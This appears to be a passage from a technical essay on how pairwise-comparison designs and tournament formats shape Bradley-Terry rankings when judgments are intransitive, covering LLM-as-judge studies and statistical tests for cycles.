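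Depending on the shares, the score difference between A and B can lie anywhere from −1.253 to 0.847, a range of 2.100 log-odds or about 365 Elo points. The range is three times the cyclic part, as it is for every pair in any triad. The cycle among three of the image generators in the previous section had a cyclic part of only 0.067. If judges had compared just those three models, the choice of shares could have moved each score difference within a range of 0.2 log-odds, or 35 Elo points. All six rankings would still have been possible because the three models are so close.

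The choice of pairs matters less when a triad has no cycle. In the earlier example without a cycle, X beats Y and Y beats Z 70% of the time each, and X beats Z 75% of the time. The scores still depend on the shares, but the same reasoning shows that X always leads Y, and Y always leads Z, by at least 0.25, so every connected design ranks them X, Y, Z. More generally, no design can reverse the order of three items that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Weak transitivity doesn't guarantee this. If X beats Z only 60% of the time, an organiser who compares X with Y and X with Z, but never Y with Z, will place Z above Y.

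### Designs that rank by average win rate

The fitted ranking has a simple meaning for one large family of designs. Suppose an organiser picks the two items in each query independently, choosing item i with frequency f(i), and redraws both if they are the same item. Each pair's share of the queries is then proportional to the product of the two items' frequencies, f(i) × f(j). Tang and colleagues prove that under such a product distribution, the Bradley-Terry ranking matches the ranking by weighted average win rate, where each opponent counts in proportion to its frequency.

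The proof takes only a few lines. In the balance condition for item i, every term contains f(i), so it cancels:

Σ f(j) × p(i,j) = Σ f(j) × m(i,j)

The sums can include item i as its own opponent, with a win probability of one half, since this adds the same amount to both sides. The left side is then the weighted average win rate of item i. The right side is the average number of wins the model would predict for a new item with score s(i) against all the items. This is the same function of s(i) for every item, and it increases with the score, so an item with a higher weighted average win rate must have a higher score.

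If all items have the same frequency, every pair receives an equal share, and the ranking follows the average win rate, or Borda score. In the running example, the average win rates are 0.55 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.45 for C, so equal shares give the order A, B, C. Tang and colleagues note that the Borda order is always correct if the judgments satisfy strong transitivity, but can be wrong if they satisfy only weak transitivity.

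The result also holds when the fit includes a penalty for large scores. Developers of language models often add this penalty, which keeps the scores finite when one item has won every query. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025), the balance condition for equal shares then has an extra term, a constant times the item's score. This term also rises with the score, so the penalty pulls the scores together without changing their order.

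For three items, the theorem covers every design that includes all three pairs, because any three positive shares are proportional to the pairwise products of three item frequencies. The design with shares of 45%, 45% and 10% corresponds to frequencies of 15% for A, 69% for B and 15% for C, so it ranks A and C mainly by their results against B. A usually beats B and B usually beats C, so A finishes far ahead of C, and C's advantage over A has little effect. With four or more items, there are more pairs than items, and most designs are not product distributions. In those designs, no single weighting of the items describes the mix of opponents that each item faces.

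### Duplicates in the pool

Equal shares favor no pair over another, but they still depend on which items are in the pool. Suppose someone adds a duplicate of C to the running example. The duplicate beats A and B exactly as often as C does, and beats C half the time. Judges compare all six pairs equally often.

| Item | Average win rate without the duplicate | Average win rate with the duplicate |
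|---|---|---|
| A | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.567 |
| C | 0.450 | 0.467 |
| Duplicate of C | – | 0.467 |

B replaces A in first place, although the judgments of the original pairs haven't changed. A usually loses to C and is now compared with it twice. B benefits because it usually beats C. B's fitted score goes from 0.13 below A's to 0.20 above it.

Adding a duplicate of C has the same effect as changing how often each pair is queried. Queries between C and its copy contain no information about A or B, and the remaining queries give AC and BC each twice as much weight as AB. Without the duplicate, giving AB 20% of the queries and AC and BC 40% each would produce the same score differences among A, B and C. So even an organiser who queries every pair equally often influences the weights by choosing which items to include. If the judgments were additive, the duplicate would receive the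 same score as C, and the gaps between the other scores would not change.

Procaccia and colleagues study this problem in reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers for use in training. They prove that, even with unlimited data, adding a near-duplicate of an existing answer can change the scores from the standard fit by more than a small amount. This can happen even when each annotator is consistent and follows a Bradley-Terry model, because the annotators' scores differ and their pooled win probabilities need not be additive.

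The researchers illustrate the result with descriptions of Paris written by a language model, GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When the researchers trained a reward model on the original descriptions, those about romance received the highest average score. After they added near-duplicates of some descriptions, those about art scored highest. This is a constructed case with simulated annotators, so it doesn't measure how often near-duplicates affect real training data. But each description appeared in only one comparison, so the case shows that the effect can carry over from tables of repeated comparisons to a network that scores new text.

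### A wrong order without any cycle

Strong transitivity guarantees the right order for three items under any design, but for larger pools only under equal shares. Tang and colleagues give an example with five items whose true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and whose win probabilities satisfy strong transitivity. Item 2 beats item 3 in 60% of their games. The schedule has only four pairs, each with a quarter of the games.

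| Pair | Win probability of the first item | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% | 4.60 |
| 2 against 4 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 4 against 5 | 51% | 0.04 |
| 3 against 5 | 99% | 4.60 |

These pairs form a spanning tree, so adding up log-odds gives the long-run scores. With item 5 set to zero, the scores are 0.04 for item 4, 0.89 for item 2, 4.60 for item 3 and 5.48 for item 1. The model therefore predicts that item 3 would beat item 2 in 98% of games, but the true rate is 40%.

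The fitted ranking wrongly places item 3 above item 2 because only item 3 is compared directly with item 5. Judges nearly always prefer item 3 in that comparison. They would prefer item 2 to item 5 just as often, but they never see that pair. Item 2's score depends instead on its modest advantage over item 4, which is barely better than item 5. If every pair had an equal share of the comparisons, item 2 would have an average win rate of 0.575 and item 3 would have 0.500, and the order would be correct.

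Tang and colleagues then checked whether the usual measure of uncertainty would reveal the problem. They simulated 10,000 games from this schedule and calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, drawing new samples from the recorded games and refitting the scores each time. From 100 such samples, the 90% interval was 0.72 to 1.17 for item 2 and 4.18 to 4.68 for item 3. These narrow, widely separated intervals support the wrong order. Bootstrapping can't reveal the problem because every new sample contains the same four pairs in nearly the same proportions. It measures how much the scores would vary if the organiser repeated the same schedule, not how they would change under another one.

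A fit can become confident in a wrong order for reasons other than the mix of pairs. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking control policies for robots, describes a case in which more data make a Bradley-Terry fit more confident that one policy is better than another, although the first policy's average performance is worse (0.70 against 0.85). The higher-ranked policy either completes the whole task or fails completely. Comparisons record only which policy did better, not by how much, so changing each pair's share of them would not correct the ranking.

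### How real pairings depart from a product distribution

Whether the theorem about average win rates applies in practice depends on how opponents are paired. For each of their eight collections of results, Tang and colleagues estimated ratings from one half and calculated the correlation between opponents' ratings in the other half. Under a product distribution, an item's opponents don't depend on how good it is, so the correlation should be close to zero.

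| Collection | Correlation between opponents' ratings |
|---|---|
| Scrabble | 0.57 |
| StarCraft | 0.46 |
| Chess | 0.40 |
| Arena (language models) | 0.37 |
| Renju | 0.36 |
| Go | 0.29 |
| Tennis | 0.19 |
| Hearthstone | −0.07 |

In seven of the eight collections, strong players tend to meet strong opponents and weak players weak ones. In the chess data, most games are between players less than 20 percentiles apart in the ranking. Hearthstone is the exception, with a slight negative correlation between opponents' strengths. This is partly due to the small pool, since the correlation would be −0.04 if each of 27 decks played every other deck equally often.

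A positive correlation rules out a product distribution, so in these seven collections the fitted ranking need not match any weighted average win rate. The correlation alone does not show how far the ranking has moved as a result, because that also depends on how far the judgments are from additive and whether the departures from additivity are concentrated in pairs that seldom meet. Scrabble has the strongest correlation and 15,000 players, most of whom never face each other, so much of the evidence for comparing distant players comes through long chains of intermediate opponents. Arena has a moderate correlation, but its votes are close to additive, so small changes of order among models with similar scores are more likely there than large shifts.

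The correlation, like the balance condition, also assumes that each collection's pairing distribution stayed constant. In chess and many online games, ratings partly determine who plays whom, so each pair's share of the games changes as the ratings change.

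## Round robins, knockouts, Swiss pairing and fixed opponents

Organisers usually choose a schedule, such as a league or a knockout, which determines each pair's share of the queries. In *Tournament design*, Devriesere, Csató and Goossens (2024) review the research on sports schedules and name three basic formats: the round robin, the knockout and the Swiss system. Two other formats, the incomplete round robin and comparison with one fixed opponent, save queries by leaving out most pairs. The number of queries needed varies widely across the formats.

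| Schedule | Pairs for n items | Pairs for 32 items |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin | n(n − 1)/2 | 496 |
| Incomplete round robin, r opponents each | nr/2 | 128 if r = 8 |
| Swiss system | n/2 per round | 80 in five rounds |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 31 |
| One fixed opponent | n − 1 | 31 |

### Round robin

In a round robin, every item meets every other equally often, so the long-run ranking follows the average win rate. In the running example, that ranking is A, B, C.

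A short round robin often fails to rank the items in a cycle. If judges answer one query per pair, A wins both of its comparisons with a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%, B with 21% and C with 18%. In the remaining 33% of cases, each item wins once, and the usual chess tie-breaks don't separate them. The Buchholz score adds up the points of an item's opponents, and the Sonneborn-Berger score adds up the points of the opponents it beat, so all three items tie on both.

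### Knockout

In a knockout, the loser of each match drops out, so n items need n − 1 matches to produce a winner. With three items, one skips the first round (a bye) and then meets the winner of the match between the other two. The table shows each item's chance of winning the knockout in the running example if one query decides each match.

| Item with the bye | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
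| A | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| B | 28% | 54% | 18% |
| C | 28% | 21% | 51% |

Whichever item has the bye is the most likely winner. If A has it, for instance, A meets B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time. A beats B 70% of the time and C 40% of the time, so its chance of winning the knockout is (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.61.

An item without the bye has to beat both others, so its chance of winning is the 28%, 21% or 18% from the round robin. The item with the bye has its round-robin chance plus the full 33% chance that the answers would run in a circle, because in a circle the first match always eliminates the one item it would lose to.

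Byes also help when judgments are consistent, because match results can still form a circle by chance. With additive judgments that have the same fitted scores as the running example, the bye holder would win 55% of the time if it was A, 50% if B and 45% if C. Extra queries make a knockout less dependent on the draw if there is no cycle, and more dependent on it if there is one. When the majority of 101 queries decides each match, the bye holder in the running example wins about 98% of the time or more, whichever item it is. With the additive judgments, A is the favorite under every draw, winning nearly 80% of the time with the bye and about two thirds without it.

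A full bracket has no byes, but a weak opponent has the same effect. If a fourth item, D, loses to everything, the item that meets D in the first round is sure to reach the final. With a random draw, A, B and C are equally likely to meet D, and their chances of winning the bracket become 39%, 32% and 29%, respectively.

### Agenda order in majority voting

Committees often vote in the same way, putting two proposals to a vote, then the winner against a third, and so on until every proposal has entered. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, describes how the order of entry can affect the result when voters are sincere, meaning that they back whichever proposal they prefer at each vote. If one proposal beats every other by a majority, it wins under any order. Otherwise the winner comes from the top cycle, the smallest group of proposals whose members all beat everything outside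 the group, and each member of that group wins under some order.

Entering late helps because a late proposal has fewer opponents to beat. In a cycle of three, the last to enter always wins. In larger cycles, entering last is neither necessary nor sufficient to win, but Miller shows that the first two members of the top cycle to enter can never win, because one loses to the other and the survivor loses to a later member. Niemi and Gretlein (1985), in *A precise restatement and extension of Black's theorem on voting orders*, conclude that someone who knows the majorities, and knows that no proposal beats all the others, should pick a specific order, which may not put their favorite last. Someone who doesn't know the majorities should enter the proposals in reverse order of preference, with their favorite last.

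If voters are sincere, a computer can quickly find an order of votes that suits the agenda setter whenever one exists, according to *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015). *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) credits Richard McKelvey with the point, made in 1976, that an agenda setter can exploit a cycle to get her favorite policy if voters don't look ahead to later votes. According to the abstract of *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, the literature gives an agenda setter near-dictatorial influence over sincere voters and much less over strategic ones, but her influence over strategic voters grows again when the theory includes all the agendas that parliaments use. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which began with a flying club's vote on its aircraft fleet, offers some experimental evidence. It concludes that controlling the agenda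 alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but leaves open how wide that range of circumstances is.

Sincerity is a more natural assumption for people who judge essays or chatbot answers than for legislators, because these judges usually see one pair at a time and don't know which pair comes next. But the organiser seldom knows in advance which item in each pair most judges prefer.

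### Fixing a knockout through its seeding

Computer scientists study the corresponding question in sport, whether an organiser who knows who would beat whom can draw up a bracket that a chosen player wins. Most of their results assume that every outcome is certain, the number of players is a power of two, and every player needs the same number of victories to win the tournament.

When results contain cycles, the draw can decide which of many players wins a knockout, whereas without cycles the best player always wins. *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams, 2015) proves that a player who beats as many others as anyone does has at least one winning bracket, meaning a draw in which that player wins the tournament. The paper also studies a model in which players have a true order, but in each pair the weaker player wins with a small probability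 p, and the result then stays fixed. With n players, if p is at least of the order of (ln n)/n, every player, including the weakest, is very likely to have a winning bracket. For 1,024 players, (ln n)/n is 0.7%, although the theorem determines the required rate only up to a constant factor. A much lower rate could not be enough, because the weakest player would have to beat log₂ n opponents to win, or ten in this case.

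According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), Aziz and colleagues proved in 2014 that finding a bracket in which the favorite wins is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely to exist. The best known algorithms take time that roughly doubles with each added player. Wang and colleagues show that the problem becomes tractable if the favorite can lose to only a few players or can beat only a few.

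Many tournaments also limit organisers' freedom by seeding the strongest players, placing them so that they can't meet early. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2022), in *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds*, give the example of professional men's tennis, where a draw of 32 has eight seeds and the top two can't meet before the final. Such rules can prevent organisers from arranging a bracket that a chosen player would win. Even a player who beats all but one of the others, and who beats someone who beats that one, may have no valid winning bracket. Without seeds, a player would only need to beat half the field and, for each player they lose to, beat someone who beats that player. But when outcomes are random and every player has at least a small chance against every other, all players are still likely to have a winning bracket, even with seeds.

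These theorems assume that the organiser knows every result in advance. In the running example, an organiser who knew only the win probabilities could raise A's chance of winning from 28% to 61%, but couldn't guarantee a win.

### Swiss system

The Swiss system keeps every item in the tournament for a fixed number of rounds. Each round pairs items that have similar records and have not yet met. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (Csató and Sziklai, 2026) traces the system to Julius Müller, a Swiss teacher, and a chess tournament in 1895. Bridge, Go and many e-sports competitions now use it too.

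How Swiss pairing treats a cycle depends on the number of rounds. In the running example with D, the item that always loses, the two unbeaten items meet in the second round, just as in a knockout. After two rounds, the only item with a perfect record is therefore the one that would have won the corresponding knockout, and the draw matters just as much. A third round adds the missing pairs and completes a round robin. A, B and C then tie 33% of the time, and the draw no longer matters. With 32 items and no ties in matches, the first five rounds contain a knockout in the same way, and 31 rounds would make a round robin. Real tournaments stop in between, usually much nearer the knockout. Their additional matches are mostly between items with similar records, and pairs far apart in strength may never meet.

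### Accuracy per match

Researchers usually compare formats by simulation. They assume a true ranking and a table of win probabilities, play the tournament many times and measure how closely the results match the true ranking. *The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2021) did this for 32 players, with a million runs for each of six sets of win probabilities. In its knockout, eliminated players kept playing for the lower places, so there were 80 matches, the same as in a five-round Swiss tournament.

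The table shows how often the Swiss ranking had fewer pairs in the wrong order than the knockout ranking.

| Win probabilities | Swiss system more accurate |
|---|---|
| Chess ratings | 56% |
| Football ratings | 67% |
| Tennis ratings | 71% |
| Artificial, small differences in skill | 64% |
| Artificial, medium differences | 90% |
| Artificial, large differences | 94% |

The two formats differed less when the goal was only to pick the winner. Repeating the same pairs was inefficient, since a knockout with three games per match needed 240 games but reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs by less than 8%. Seeding by the true ranking improved accuracy by up to 10%, but seeding by realistic past ratings improved it by at most 3%.

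Devriesere and colleagues report in their review that earlier studies rated the Swiss system lower, but Sziklai and colleagues compared it with other formats using equal numbers of matches. Devriesere and colleagues also find broad agreement that round robins are more accurate than knockouts. In a simulation of the Czech ice hockey league, adding a playoff after a double round robin lowered the strongest team's chance of winning the title from 48% to 39%.

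These simulations provide little evidence about cycles. Sziklai and colleagues required strong stochastic transitivity and left its relaxation to later work. Csató and Sziklai, who found that more rounds make the Swiss system more accurate, took their win probabilities from ratings, so their simulations had no cycles either. A few older studies in the review allowed arbitrary tables of win probabilities. Their formulas would work for a cycle, but their measure of a format was how often the best player won, and it isn't clear who the best player is in a cycle. The advantage of the Swiss system over the knockout may well carry over to judgments with a small cyclic part, but the studies provide no evidence about strongly cyclic judgments.

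### Incomplete round robins

An incomplete round robin fixes its pairs in advance but leaves out many of the possible ones. UEFA, the European football association, has used this format for its club competitions since the 2024/25 season. Each of the 36 clubs in a competition plays six or eight different opponents. With eight opponents per club, 144 of the 630 possible pairs meet. Statisticians reserve the term "balanced" for designs in which every two items meet equally often. When items are compared two at a time, this requires a full round robin. Most incomplete schedules balance only the number of matches per item.

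This weaker balance doesn't neutralise a cycle. We can add a different fourth item, E, to the running example and let it win half its queries against each of the others. There are then three designs in which every item meets two of the other three equally often.

| Pairs left out | Long-run ranking |
|---|---|
| AC and BE | A, then B and E tied, then C |
| AB and CE | B, E, C, A |
| AE and BC | C, A, E, B |

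A, B and C each come first under one design, although every item receives the same number of queries in all three. The full round robin ranks the items in the same order as the first design. More opponents per item would reduce the effect of the design on the ranking, since each score would average over more links. If the cyclic parts on different links were unrelated, the error in a score would shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of opponents.

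Some designers equalise the total strength of each team's opponents. That makes plain win counts fairer, but a Bradley-Terry fit already corrects for the strength of opponents. The fit doesn't correct for chance pairings with opponents that an item does unusually well against. Devriesere and colleagues knew of no study that had measured the accuracy of incomplete round robins.

### One fixed opponent

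The simplest schedule compares every item with the same baseline and ranks the items by their win rates against it. With three items, each choice of baseline gives one of the spanning trees from the previous section. In the running example, the order is C, A, B with A as the baseline; A, B, C with B; and B, C, A with C. The item that beats the baseline always ranks first, so each baseline gives a different winner. Because the compared pairs form no loop, the fit does not reveal that the judgments are intransitive.

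Rankings can change with the baseline even when there are no cycles. Weak stochastic transitivity allows such changes, but strong stochastic transitivity rules them out. This holds for other designs with three items, and for a fixed baseline with any number of items. If rankings differ between baselines by more than chance allows, strong transitivity has failed, but there may still be no cycle.

### A test with language models as judges

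*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) examines this schedule in AlpacaEval, an automatic test of language models. AlpacaEval gives each model the same 805 instructions, and another language model judges the answers against those of a fixed baseline. The judges in the study were older models, a late-2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Because they were not people, the study shows how schedules behave with imperfect judges, but not how often human preferences form cycles.

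The researchers compared 20 models. For each pair of answers, the judge's output gave a probability that one was better. Judges often favor an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders, twice each, and averaged the four results. They then looked for inconsistent triads on single instructions, using one set of three models for each of four situations. The table shows two of these situations, one with well-separated models (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B and Mistral-7B) and one with similar models (Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and an early GPT-4).

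| Judge and models compared | Inconsistent triads, near-ties counted | Inconsistent triads, near-ties not treated separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, well-separated models | 3.98% | 0.25% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, similar models | 8.45% | 2.86% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, well-separated models | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, similar models | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The larger figures include inconsistencies involving ties as well as cycles. Any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie, and a triad is inconsistent if, for example, X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but X beats Z. Without the tie band, the count for similar models under GPT-4-Turbo falls to 23 of 805 instructions. Most of the inconsistency under GPT-3.5-Turbo disappears, because averaging over both orders had left many of its preferences close to 50%.

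Part of the inconsistency came from position bias. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order of the two responses reversed at least one of the three preferences on over 96% of instructions. Judging each pair in both orders instead of one random order reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistent triads by 17% to 44%. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning first made it less sensitive to order, but raised the number of inconsistent triads among the similar models from 68 to 153, counting near-ties.

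With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and its preferences averaged over the instructions, none of the 1,140 possible triads among the 20 models formed a cycle. One cycle appeared when the researchers used a single judgment per pair in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The cycle disappeared with the more careful procedure, so position bias or chance probably caused it.

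The averages were still not additive. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the 20 contestants, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If the averages were additive, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The cyclic part for these three models is about 0.06, close to the value for the weak cycle among the image generators.

Even so, the choice of baseline affected the ranking. Xu and colleagues produced 20 rankings, using each of the 20 models as the baseline once. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20, and on average 61% had the same rank in any two. Both measures count a move of one place as a change, and neither distinguishes real violations of strong transitivity from sampling error. A win rate over 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, which is enough to swap closely matched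 models.

The researchers then ran a full round robin and fitted Bradley-Terry scores. They adjusted their own results for the judge's preference for long answers and compared the ranking with human votes on Chatbot Arena. The Spearman correlation was 96.4%, against 95.0% for AlpacaEval's fixed baseline, and the Kendall correlation was 86.3% against 82.1%. Among the 190 possible pairs of 20 models, the Kendall figures mean that the round robin ordered 13 pairs differently from the human ranking, and the fixed baseline 17. The improvement is small for so many more comparisons, and with only 20 models it could be partly due to chance.

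To save comparisons, Xu and colleagues designed a method in the spirit of the Swiss system, called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM). It adds models to the ranking one at a time:

1. Compare the new model with a randomly chosen model from the ranking, on all the instructions.
2. Refit the Bradley-Terry scores.
3. Compare the new model with the one whose score is now closest to its own, among those it hasn't met, and refit.
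4. Repeat step 3 until the new model has met about log₂ s opponents, where s is the number of models already ranked.

By this rule, ranking 20 models takes 65 pairs instead of 190, and adding a model to a list of 100 takes 7 instead of 100. In 2,000 random trials for each pool size, SWIM agreed with the human ranking almost exactly as well as the round robin did, and better than AlpacaEval at every size. These trials did not adjust for answer length. They also used the same average preferences, which contained no cycles. They therefore show that SWIM saves comparisons when judgments are close to additive, but they don't show how it would rank items that form a cycle.

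## Which sets of pairs can reveal a cycle

A loop is a chain of compared pairs that returns to its starting item. In a design without loops, such as comparing every item with one fixed baseline, the scores fit every observed win rate exactly, so they can't reveal a cycle. An organiser who wants to find cycles has to include some loops and collect enough answers on each pair in them to tell a real inconsistency from chance.

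### Counting the checks

Connecting K items takes at least K − 1 pairs. Once the items are connected, each further pair closes a loop, so a connected design with E pairs has E − (K − 1) independent loops, meaning that no loop's result follows from the results of the others. Each loop provides one check on whether the judgments are additive. If they are, the log-odds of the pair that closes the loop equal the sum of the log-odds along the route that already connected its two items.

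| Design for 20 items | Pairs | Independent loops | Complete triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline or knockout | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Single ring | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Random pairs | 57 | 38 | about 30 on average |
| Round robin | 190 | 171 | 1,140 |

The round robin has far more triads than independent loops because the triads overlap. With 57 random pairs, there are fewer triads than independent loops, and about ten of the pairs typically belong to no complete triad. An analyst who checks only triads would ignore the answers on those pairs.

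Closing loops doesn't help with pairs that nobody compared. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, point out that the data fit any win probability for such a pair equally well, so a test can only cover the pairs that judges saw. Within a loop, a nonzero sum of log-odds shows that something is inconsistent, but not whether one link is far out of line or all of them are slightly out.

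### Triads and longer loops

Suppose judges compare four items, P, Q, R and S, only in a ring. P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats S and S beats P, each 60% of the time. The log-odds around the ring sum to 4 × 0.405 = 1.62, so the judgments are inconsistent. All four fitted scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. A search for inconsistent triads would miss the cycle, because no three of the items are all compared with one another.

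Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, give a similar example with a ring of six items. They split whatever the scores can't explain into a local part, which comes from triads, and a global part, which appears only around longer loops. (Their technical names are the curl and harmonic components.)

The global part exists only because some pairs are missing. If the organiser adds the pair PR, the ring splits into the triads PQR and PRS. These triads include PR in opposite directions, so it cancels when their sums are added. The total is still 1.62 however judges compare P and R, so at least one triad must be inconsistent. In a round robin, every loop splits into triads, so checking the triads is enough to detect any inconsistency. Jiang and colleagues compare this to currency trading. If every pair of currencies trades directly and no round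 trip through three currencies makes a profit, longer round trips can't make one either.

They also suggest that if nearly all the inconsistency is local, the order of the items ranked 27th, 28th and 29th may mean little, but the order of those ranked 4th, 60th and 100th is reliable. This holds only if the inconsistent triads consist of similar items, which the analyst has to check, since a triad can also include both the best item and the worst.

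The size of the inconsistent part needs similar care, because chance adds to it, and adds more when each pair has few votes. *On Evaluating Perceptual Quality of Online User-Generated Videos* (2018) applied the split to people's judgments of video quality and reported a total inconsistency of 67%, local and global parts together, so the scores accounted for about a third. For the image generators described earlier, the scores accounted for almost 99%. Because of the effect of chance, these two figures don't show that opinions about videos are more cyclic.

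### How dense a random design must be

Many organisers pick pairs at random, and mathematicians have worked out when triads are enough in such designs. Kahle, in *Topology of random clique complexes*, considered n items in which each pair has the same chance p of being linked. If p lies between roughly 1/n and 1/√n, the graph almost always contains loops that don't split into complete triads. In *Sharp vanishing thresholds for cohomology of random flag complexes* (2012), he showed that these loops disappear abruptly once p passes the upper threshold. (Jiang and colleagues quote the range as 1/n² to 1/n, which can't be right, since graphs that sparse have hardly any loops.)

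A random graph becomes connected when p is about (ln n)/n, which for large n falls inside Kahle's range. A random design with barely enough pairs to produce a ranking will therefore have loops that triads can't check. In *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs*, Osting, Xiong and colleagues (2015) report that a ranking needs at least on the order of n log n different pairs, and that on the order of n^(3/2) are enough to remove the global part.

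These growth rates describe large n and don't give the exact number of pairs needed for a particular set of items. For 20 items, 1/√n is 22%, but the 57 random pairs in the table are 30% of all pairs and still contain fewer triads than loops. By a rough calculation for finite n, the expected number of compared pairs outside every triad drops below one at about 89 of the 190 pairs for 20 items, and at about 1,330 of the 4,950 pairs for 100 items. Some datasets are far denser. Jiang and colleagues derived pairwise comparisons from the star ratings in a large Netflix dataset. Although viewers had left more than 99% of the possible ratings blank, fewer than 0.22% of the pairs of films were missing.

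### Counting cyclic triads

The oldest test for cycles dates from 1940, when Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting cyclic triads. If every pair has one winner, the count needs only each item's number of wins, w:

cyclic triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

The first term is the number of triads. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one item beats both others, so the second term counts these triads by adding up the number of pairs of items that each item beat. For example, if five items have 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins, there are 10 triads and 6 + 3 = 9 of them have no cycle, so the remaining one has a cycle. If a pair has several answers, the analyst first replaces them with the majority answer.

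The analyst then compares the count with the number expected by chance. If 20 items are equally good, an average of 285 of the 1,140 triads, or a quarter, will be cyclic. A much lower count shows that the judges can tell the items apart, but their preferences may still contain a few real cycles that go unnoticed among the accidental ones.

Researchers have screened online raters with a related measure, the share of a participant's triads that are transitive. A low share suggests careless clicking. *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* (Xu, Yan and Yao, 2014) notes that the measure works only if the participant has judged every pair equally often. The Kendall-Smith formula also needs all the pairs, and both measures ignore how large the majorities are.

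### Testing the residuals

The margins matter in the tests of Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. Their theory is for graded outcomes, such as the points margin in a game, and assumes that the average margin between two items equals the difference of their scores. For each compared pair, the analyst takes the average margin ȳ(i,j) over n(i,j) outcomes and subtracts the fitted score difference:

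R = Σ n(i,j) × (ȳ(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j)))²

Jiang and colleagues had already proposed this sum as a "certificate of reliability", but gave no rule for deciding when it is too large. Singh and Davidov show that if additivity holds and the outcomes vary normally around their means with variance σ², then R/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with E − (K − 1) degrees of freedom. On average, chance adds σ² to R for each independent loop, so a value of R well above σ² times the number of independent loops is evidence against additivity.

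A simulation study compared three tests on data with 30 items, 10 outcomes for each of the 435 pairs, and two overlapping cyclic triads. The table shows each test's power, or how often it detected the inconsistency.

| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| Kendall-Smith count | 0.078 |
| Count of triads whose average margins fail to sum to zero | 0.496 |
| Residual test | 0.818 |

The Kendall-Smith count detected cycles little better than reporting one at random 5% of the time. Using the margins helps, and so does adding up the evidence from all pairs instead of judging each triad separately.

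An analyst who knew which triads were likely to be cyclic could improve detection further by testing those triads directly. With three weaker cyclic triads, a test aimed at exactly those triads had a power of 0.709, compared with 0.366 for the residual test. But a test aimed at the wrong triads can do much worse than the residual test. When the cyclic triads were twice as strong, the residual test detected them 99.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for a test aimed at the wrong ones.

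### Inconsistency that the test cannot detect

Singh and Davidov also prove that their test can't detect inconsistency from some sets of pairs, however much data there is. If the compared pairs form a tree, R is always zero. If they avoid every inconsistent triad, the test gives a positive result no more often than it would for additive judgments.

They conclude that the test can detect an inconsistency if and only if the compared pairs include a complete inconsistent triad, but the pairs only need to include an inconsistent loop of any length. The ring of P, Q, R and S has no triads, yet its average outcomes differ from the fitted score differences on all four links, so the test statistic R grows with every additional answer.

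Even comparing every pair can fail to reveal cycles when the pool is large. Singh and Davidov study what happens as the number of items grows while the number of outcomes per pair stays fixed. If the number of cyclic triads grows more slowly than the number of items, and their strength stays bounded, the power of the test falls towards its false-alarm rate, because chance variation from all the other loops obscures the few inconsistent ones.

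With just one outcome per pair, the analyst also can't tell inconsistency from ordinary variation without knowing σ² from elsewhere. Singh and Davidov propose naming a small group of suspect items in advance and estimating the variation from the rest. In simulations with six correctly named suspects and a third of all pairs compared, this test detected the cycles in 43% of runs with 30 items and 31% with 200. It is less useful when nobody knows which items to suspect, and Singh and Davidov say that finding them may be as hard as detecting the inconsistency.

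### Very uneven designs

Moderate unevenness in the number of outcomes per pair has little effect on statistical power. When Singh and Davidov let the number vary randomly around an average of 10, the power stayed between 0.36 and 0.38, about the same as with exactly 10 per pair.

Extreme unevenness matters much more. In another simulation, 30 items formed a chain in which each neighbouring pair had 20 outcomes. Two more pairs, which closed loops near one end of the chain, had 20 and 10 outcomes, and all other pairs had 2.5 on average. One cyclic triad lay among the pairs with 20 outcomes. The full residual test detected it only 10.7% of the time, while a version that summed only the residuals of pairs with at least 20 outcomes detected it 68.9% of the time.

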